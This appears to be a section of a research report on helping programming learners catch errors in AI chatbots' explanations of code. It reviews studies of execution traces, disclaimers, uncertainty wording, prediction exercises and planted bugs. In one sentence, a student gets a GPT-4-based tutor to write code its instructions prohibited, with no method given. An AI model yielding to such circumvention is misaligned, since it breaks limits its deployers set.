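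OpenAI presents ChatGPT's ability to run code mainly as a tool for analysing data. Its *ChatGPT capabilities overview* describes running code in a secure environment to analyse spreadsheets and other structured data, and notes that the available tools depend on the user's plan and settings. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT writes and runs Python for "some data-analysis tasks". A question about a six-line function may not count as one, so the learner should explicitly ask ChatGPT to run the code.

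OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists data analysis as a feature for free users, with a separate usage limit. Everyday text messages are unlimited, apart from safeguards against abuse. A free user who has reached the data analysis limit can therefore keep asking about programs, but the answers will probably be predictions rather than results from running the code.

OpenAI's help page on data analysis mentions only Python. In January 2026, Willison found that ChatGPT could also run Bash (a language for giving commands to a computer), JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, PHP, Go, Java, Swift, Kotlin, C and C++. He confirmed that the new features worked in a free account. OpenAI had not documented them at the time, so they are less certain to remain available than Python.

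Claude's version is on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans and for new Enterprise organisations, according to Anthropic's help page as of May 2026. Users can turn it on or off under "Capabilities" in the settings, and the owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can disable it for everyone. Anthropic lists Python and JavaScript among the languages Claude can run, and debugging short pieces of code among the uses.

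Google's tool for running code supports only Python, and developers have to add it to the apps they build on Gemini. Google notes that the model then controls when the tool runs. This does not show whether Google's own Gemini app runs code. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* explains how to upload code and notebooks for analysis, but a chatbot can analyse uploaded code without running it.

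| Where the learner asks | Who can run code | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free and paid users, with a separate limit on the free plan | Python, plus 11 others in Willison's test |
| Claude | Users on all plans, unless someone has switched it off | Python and JavaScript, possibly others |
| An app built on Gemini | Users of apps whose developer has added the tool | Python only |

ChatGPT's Python environment can also keep variables from one run to the next. If a learner forgets to define a variable, the program might still work there because an earlier run defined it, but then crash on the learner's own computer. Asking ChatGPT to run the program in a new session avoids this.

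### Getting real steps as well as a real output

The chatbot needs a record of the steps from an actual run to explain them reliably. A learner can ask it to add a line that prints the variables on every pass through a loop, run the program and show the raw output.

The program in Google's prime-number example prints all 50 primes as well as their total, so a reader can check that the list is complete and add it up. But it does not print the divisors it tried for each number, so any account of those divisions would still be a prediction.

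The model can also misread a recorded trace, as PaLM 2 often did in the study by Ni and colleagues. Current models are much better, but the reasons they give for each change are still generated text, so the learner has to check them against the code.

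## Which interfaces and exercises help people catch errors?

Showing a program's real values next to the AI's text is the most direct way to help people catch errors, but the closest controlled study had only 17 participants. Warnings and shorter answers have had modest effects on learners who use chatbots. Exercises built on faulty AI code get students to read and repair it, but the largest study did not test whether the students learned from this.

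Most of the evidence comes from related tasks rather than program traces. It also matters whether the researchers measured errors caught, learning, trust or only preference.

### Explanations based on a real run

Python Tutor's optional AI tutor is a chat box below the code and the diagram of the program's state. Guo (2025) explains in *Using Generative AI to Build Generative AI* that the site sends a language model the learner's question, the code, the displayed state and the text the program has printed. Standing instructions tell the model to write for a beginner, keep the reply under 300 words and change as little of the learner's code as possible. If the reply contains new code, a "Visualize Me" button lets the learner step through that code too.

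Suppose a learner steps through `count_groups("aabbbc")` to the end of the first pass and asks the model what just happened. The model receives `count = 0`, so it doesn't have to predict the value. If it still wrote that `count` was now 1, the learner could see the actual value, 0, in the diagram above the reply.

This protection covers only one moment of the run because, as Guo describes it, the model gets the current state, not the whole recording. If the learner asks at the end why the function returned 2, the current state shows that `count` is 2 but not when it rose, so the model has to work that out.

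The model also has to be good enough to use what it receives. In informal tests, Guo found that the smallest models often gave incorrect explanations, and rewriting the instructions didn't seem to help much. Responses improved when he switched to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, shortly before the launch. He did not have the resources for a formal evaluation.

The tutor also reaches only some of the site's users. In early 2025, it answered about 2,000 questions a day, while the site had more than 10,000 daily users. UC San Diego, where Guo is a professor, says the tutor is meant to explain the diagrams as an expert teacher would.

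Giving the model the whole recording would remove more of the guesswork, but not all of it. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to merge a program and its recorded trace into one text. The task requires no prediction, yet the output exactly matched the correct version for only 88% of working programs from one collection. Accuracy was nearly ten percent lower on programs that contained failures, which learners are most likely to ask about. The standard is strict, since a single misplaced value makes the whole output count as wrong. Still, the result is consistent with the false step in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, where a model had the recorded trace but described it wrongly.

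Controlled tests of explanations based on real runs also seem to be scarce. The closest is *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, in which Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a Python editor with an AI assistant and a display that continuously shows the program's values as it runs. They compared people with and without the display, and found that it could reduce both over-reliance (accepting wrong code) and under-reliance (rejecting correct code), and that it made checking less demanding for some types of task. They attribute these results to the display making it easier to check code by running it.

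The estimates are imprecise because the study had 17 people divided between the conditions. The participants also checked code rather than an explanation of code. A learner comparing a chatbot's account with real values has a simpler task in one respect, because both describe the same run and should match exactly.

People may not look at the values even when they are displayed, and some of the students interviewed about Python Tutor jumped straight to the end of the run. An interface could reduce the work further by automatically comparing the explanation with the recording and marking the first difference. In the explanation of `count_groups` that ends at 3, it would mark `count` at `i = 1`. The chatbot would have to give its values in a form that software can read, such as a table, and the interface would check only the values, not the reasons given for them.

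### Shorter answers and constant doubt

An interface can also change how the chatbot words its answers. In the statistics lesson with planted errors, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting each error. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (April 2026), Li and colleagues tested two changes to such a chatbot in a science and mathematics setting. One shortened its replies, and the other made it always express uncertainty.

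Learners who used the less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors in logic. They did not use other resources more, so they probably caught these errors by reading more carefully. This is one of the few studies that directly measured how well people catch errors. It was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the effect.

The finding may carry over to traces, where a false step is often a logical error. A false step such as "Both letters are `a`, so `count` becomes 1" is easier to spot in a short table than in a long paragraph. But a chatbot could shorten its answer by leaving out intermediate values, which might hide the first wrong step. It is safer to shorten a trace by cutting the prose and keeping every row of the table.

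People also seem to prefer shorter text. In *Beyond the Traceback*, participants rated concise AI-written error messages better for readability and mental effort than ones with more explanation, though these ratings are evidence only of preference.

The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on how much they learned. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need something else to keep them engaged in learning.

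Expressing doubt about every answer doesn't help a learner tell right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot is right about 98 of 100 short programs, it will express doubt about 49 correct answers for every wrong one, and the learner could reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

A model's expressions of doubt would be more useful if they varied with its actual chance of being wrong. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, and that adding phrases about uncertainty can help them judge it better. This study involved general users, not programmers. For traces, it is hard to know when the model should sound unsure. The model's own reports of confidence would be a poor guide, since the models Theron studied were highly confident even as they made their first mistake.

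### Disclaimers and transparency notices

Many chatbots give a general warning that they can make mistakes. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a more insistent version in 2024 with 199 students in an advanced university database course. The students first answered a difficult multiple-choice question on their own. It had five options, and more than one could be correct. They could then revise their answers with help from a tutor based on GPT-4.

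The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of six groups. In half of the groups, the tutor ended every reply with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to double-check the analysis. Before using the tutor, students saw one of three texts for at least 20 seconds: the tutor's full instructions, a short summary of its goals and restrictions, or an unrelated text on education.

The tutor often gave poor explanations for this question, so the experiment unintentionally tested how students respond to bad advice. On average, students' scores fell by 0.10 out of 1 when they revised their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

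| Average per student | With disclaimers | Without disclaimers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, out of 1 | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Options changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | 0.03 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the disclaimers had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The smaller loss of marks narrowly misses that standard, so it is suggestive evidence that disclaimers limited the harm. They did not make the tutor helpful, since both groups scored lower at the end than at the start. The fall in score also doesn't show whether students recognised any particular error, because they may just have been more reluctant to change their answers.

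The notices about the tutor's instructions and goals had no significant effect on scores. Students who saw the full instructions gained less confidence than those who saw the unrelated text, which is better when the answers are getting worse. They were also less likely to paste the question into the chat. But both notices raised expectations of how helpful the tutor would be, and students who saw them were more disappointed afterwards. One student took the restrictions as a challenge and got the tutor to write code, which the instructions prohibited.

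When asked what they would like instead, students suggested accuracy statistics, a confidence percentage for each answer, and references to the course material. Some didn't want to check the answers at all, and one asked for a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

A warning can also change behaviour without making people check anything. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-grade students in Tokyo who practised algebra with hints from a cartoon fox. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others saw only an instruction to read its messages carefully.

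The students who were warned that the fox might be unreliable asked it for more hints, about 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time taken. Asking for more hints was not an independent check, because they came from the same fox. The students may have been trying to clarify a hint they doubted, or they may have become less sure of themselves. The fox's hints contained no errors, so the experiment could not measure whether the warning helped students catch errors.

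### Highlighting uncertain code

A more precise warning would point to the part of the text most likely to be wrong. Language models assign a probability to each token they produce, so an interface could highlight the tokens with low probabilities.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared plain code with two kinds of highlighting in a study of 30 programmers using AI-written code completions. One kind marked the tokens the model had given the lowest probability, and the other marked the tokens a programmer was most likely to need to edit, according to a separate prediction.

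Programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the code they were likely to edit was highlighted. Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than no highlighting. The programmers preferred highlights that were specific, easy to interpret and not overwhelming.

The first result makes sense because a token's probability measures how expected it is, not whether the statement containing it is true. In an explanation of a function called `count_groups`, a model could give a high probability to the false statement that `count` becomes 1 at the first group. An interface that highlighted only unlikely tokens would leave that statement unmarked, and a learner might therefore assume it was correct.

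Applying the second kind of highlighting to traces would require something like a model trained to predict which steps are wrong. The trained predictors in *Beyond Accuracy* worked on whole problems, not individual steps.

### Several explanations of the same code

An interface can also present more than one explanation. Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, tested this with 971 first-year students learning C. For each of two short programs, some students saw three general explanations that GPT-4o wrote from the same prompt. Others saw one explanation that focused on what the code does, one on the programming concept behind it and one on the program's goal.

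Students given the varied explanations answered open-ended questions correctly about 8 percentage points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095). Scores on multiple-choice questions were high in both conditions, and neither those scores nor ratings of helpfulness differed much between conditions.

The researchers measured understanding, not whether people caught errors. Separate explanations of behaviour and purpose might still help with a function like `count_groups`. If the stated purpose was to count groups but the stated behaviour was to return 2 for three groups, the learner would see a contradiction to investigate. But if the function's name influenced both explanations, they would agree on 3.

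### Predicting a value before seeing it

Some interfaces make the learner do part of the work before they can use an AI's answer. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues built seven of them for *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024). One scrambles the lines of the AI's code for the learner to put back in order. Another, Lead-and-Reveal, has the learner say what needs to happen at each step before it reveals the matching line.

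In Trace-and-Predict, the exercise most relevant to program traces, the learner steps through the AI's code on a sample input while the tool displays the variables. At certain points the tool pauses, and the learner predicts what a variable will hold after the next line. The learner has three tries, then sees the answer and continues.

The researchers used this to teach students about correct code, but the same idea could expose a wrong explanation if the interface hid the chatbot's values until the learner had made a prediction. For `count_groups("aabbbc")`, it could ask for the value of `count` after the pass with `i = 1`. These are the possible outcomes when somebody is wrong:

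| Learner predicts | Chatbot's explanation | Recorded trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The learner catches the chatbot's error |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The learner discovers their own error |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The recording exposes an error they share |

The learner has to compare the first two letters to make the prediction, a step that is easy to skip when reading a finished explanation. A learner who has made this comparison also knows why the chatbot's value is wrong.

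The recorded trace is necessary because when a beginner and a chatbot disagree about a short program, the beginner will usually be the one who is wrong. Without the trace, the beginner would have to investigate every disagreement by hand.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured how well students wrote code without AI after working with similar AI-written code. They supplied AI-written code prepared in advance and assumed it was correct, so they did not test whether people caught errors. In their first study, 82 students from a data structures course each used one of the seven techniques or a plain version that showed the code and an explanation. The average score was 54.1 with Trace-and-Predict, 58.3 with Lead-and-Reveal and 31.5 with the plain version. With only 10 or 11 students per group, none of the differences were statistically significant.

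The researchers then revised the two techniques and had 42 other students use both of them as well as the plain version.

| Average result | Plain version | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later score without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Time on the task | 7.8 minutes | 14.3 minutes | 20.9 minutes |
| Reported task load, out of 100 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |

Again, the scores did not differ significantly. Lead-and-Reveal went from the highest average in the first study to the lowest in the second, which suggests that chance strongly influenced the averages, though the techniques and tasks had changed too. The extra time was statistically significant.

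Kazemitabaar and colleagues favour Lead-and-Reveal because its users' confidence matched their later scores more closely. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the plain version and 0.15 for Trace-and-Predict. All three correlations are low, and the researchers report no test of whether they differ, so this is weak evidence that the technique makes learners better judges of their own ability.

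### Repairing planted bugs

Teachers can also give students faulty AI code on purpose. In the first study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, a technique called Verify-and-Review added three or four errors to the AI's code, which the student had to find and fix. Students reported more frustration with it than with the plain version (72.7 against 46.7 out of 100), but the difference did not meet the stricter standard the researchers set for multiple comparisons. Six of the 11 students who used it said the errors confused them. Others said the hints gave away so much that they didn't need to think.

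The researchers behind *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* tried a gentler version, with one small bug at a time, in a first-year C course at the University of Auckland in 2025. Their analysis covers 917 students and 2,636 sessions, each consisting of one student's work on one problem. There were five problems, and students had to solve two for credit. The exercise worked as follows:

1. The student described the task in plain language, and the model GPT-4o-mini wrote a program.
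2. The platform ran the program on hidden tests. If it failed, the student received it unchanged.
3. If it passed, the same model wrote five faulty versions, and the platform gave the student the first one that could run but failed the tests.
4. If none of the five qualified, the student received the correct program.

The student could then edit the code or send another prompt. One problem was to count the negative numbers in a list. One planted bug replaced `count++`, which adds 1, with `count += 2`, so the program counted every negative number twice. Another removed the starting value of 0.

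The researchers compared how students responded to planted bugs and to ordinary ones, which arose when the model misunderstood the task or the student described it badly. These results are for the first reply in each session:

| Student's response | Planted bug | Ordinary bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Sent another prompt first | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Succeeded on the next attempt | 89.9% | 51.2% |
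| Succeeded, among those who edited first | 92.2% | 63.3% |

Planted bugs were easier to fix because the platform had inserted them into correct programs. The median repair took 4 single-character changes, compared with 24 for ordinary bugs. The researchers therefore do not attribute the difference to planting bugs. The preference for editing was also clear on only two of the five problems, both among the easier ones.

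The overall success rate also needs careful interpretation, because for students who sent another prompt it measures the model's work as much as the student's. The researchers counted these cases as successes if the model's next program would have passed without the new bug that the platform planted in it. The results for students who edited the code are more informative, because these students had to reach a working program without another prompt, though they could run their code several times.

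The study does not show that students can detect errors unaided. The researchers had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully. When a program was faulty, the platform also reported a failed test, so the students knew something was wrong and had to find and repair it. A learner who reads a chatbot's explanation of `count_groups` gets no failed test or other sign that this particular explanation is wrong.

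The study also doesn't show that the exercise improves learning, because it had no comparison group without planted bugs and didn't test students' skills before and after. It reports students' opinions rather than measurements of learning. In a questionnaire, about 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-written code. Many wrote that the exercise had helped them understand code and practise debugging.

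*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) presents AlgoGPT, an AI tutor. In one mode, the student gives instructions and the AI deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to review.

An exercise on traces could test unaided detection more directly. A teacher could collect correct explanations of short programs, change one step in some of them, and ask students to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. The students would not see a failed test, but they could check their answers afterwards against a recorded trace. Some explanations would have to stay correct, or a student who suspected everything would appear to be good at finding errors.

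### Effort, distrust and lessons that fade

The designs that require the most work from learners also take the most time. Students spent 2.66 times as long with Trace-and-Predict as with the plain version, and 15 of the 42 said they were reluctant to use it, mainly because it was slow. Outside a course, learners can switch to a chatbot that doesn't ask them questions. Asking for one or two predictions per program, at a loop's first pass or at a condition, might be more practical, but no study here tested this.

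Warnings take almost no time, but they can make people distrust correct answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, found that those who trusted it more gave more correct answers when it was right and fewer when it was wrong. Lowering trust in every answer can therefore cause errors too, and it causes more of them when the chatbot is usually right.

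Suppose a chatbot correctly predicts the output of 98 of 100 short programs, and a warning raises the share of wrong answers that a learner rejects from 15% to 30%. The learner then rejects 0.3 more wrong answers per 100 programs. If the warning also makes the learner reject 1% of the correct answers, they reject about one correct answer per 100 programs, roughly three times the number of extra wrong answers caught. Running the program avoids this problem because the learner can check the chatbot's answer against the real output.

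It is also unclear how long any of the benefits last. Learners may stop checking explanations carefully once an interface no longer requires it. Bo and colleagues caution that disclaimers may lose their effect over time, and their experiment covered a single assignment. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested students in the same session where the students used the techniques, and the Auckland exercise was a one-week assignment with no later test. Nagashima and colleagues planned a test after their lessons, but many students could not take it because classes were cancelled.
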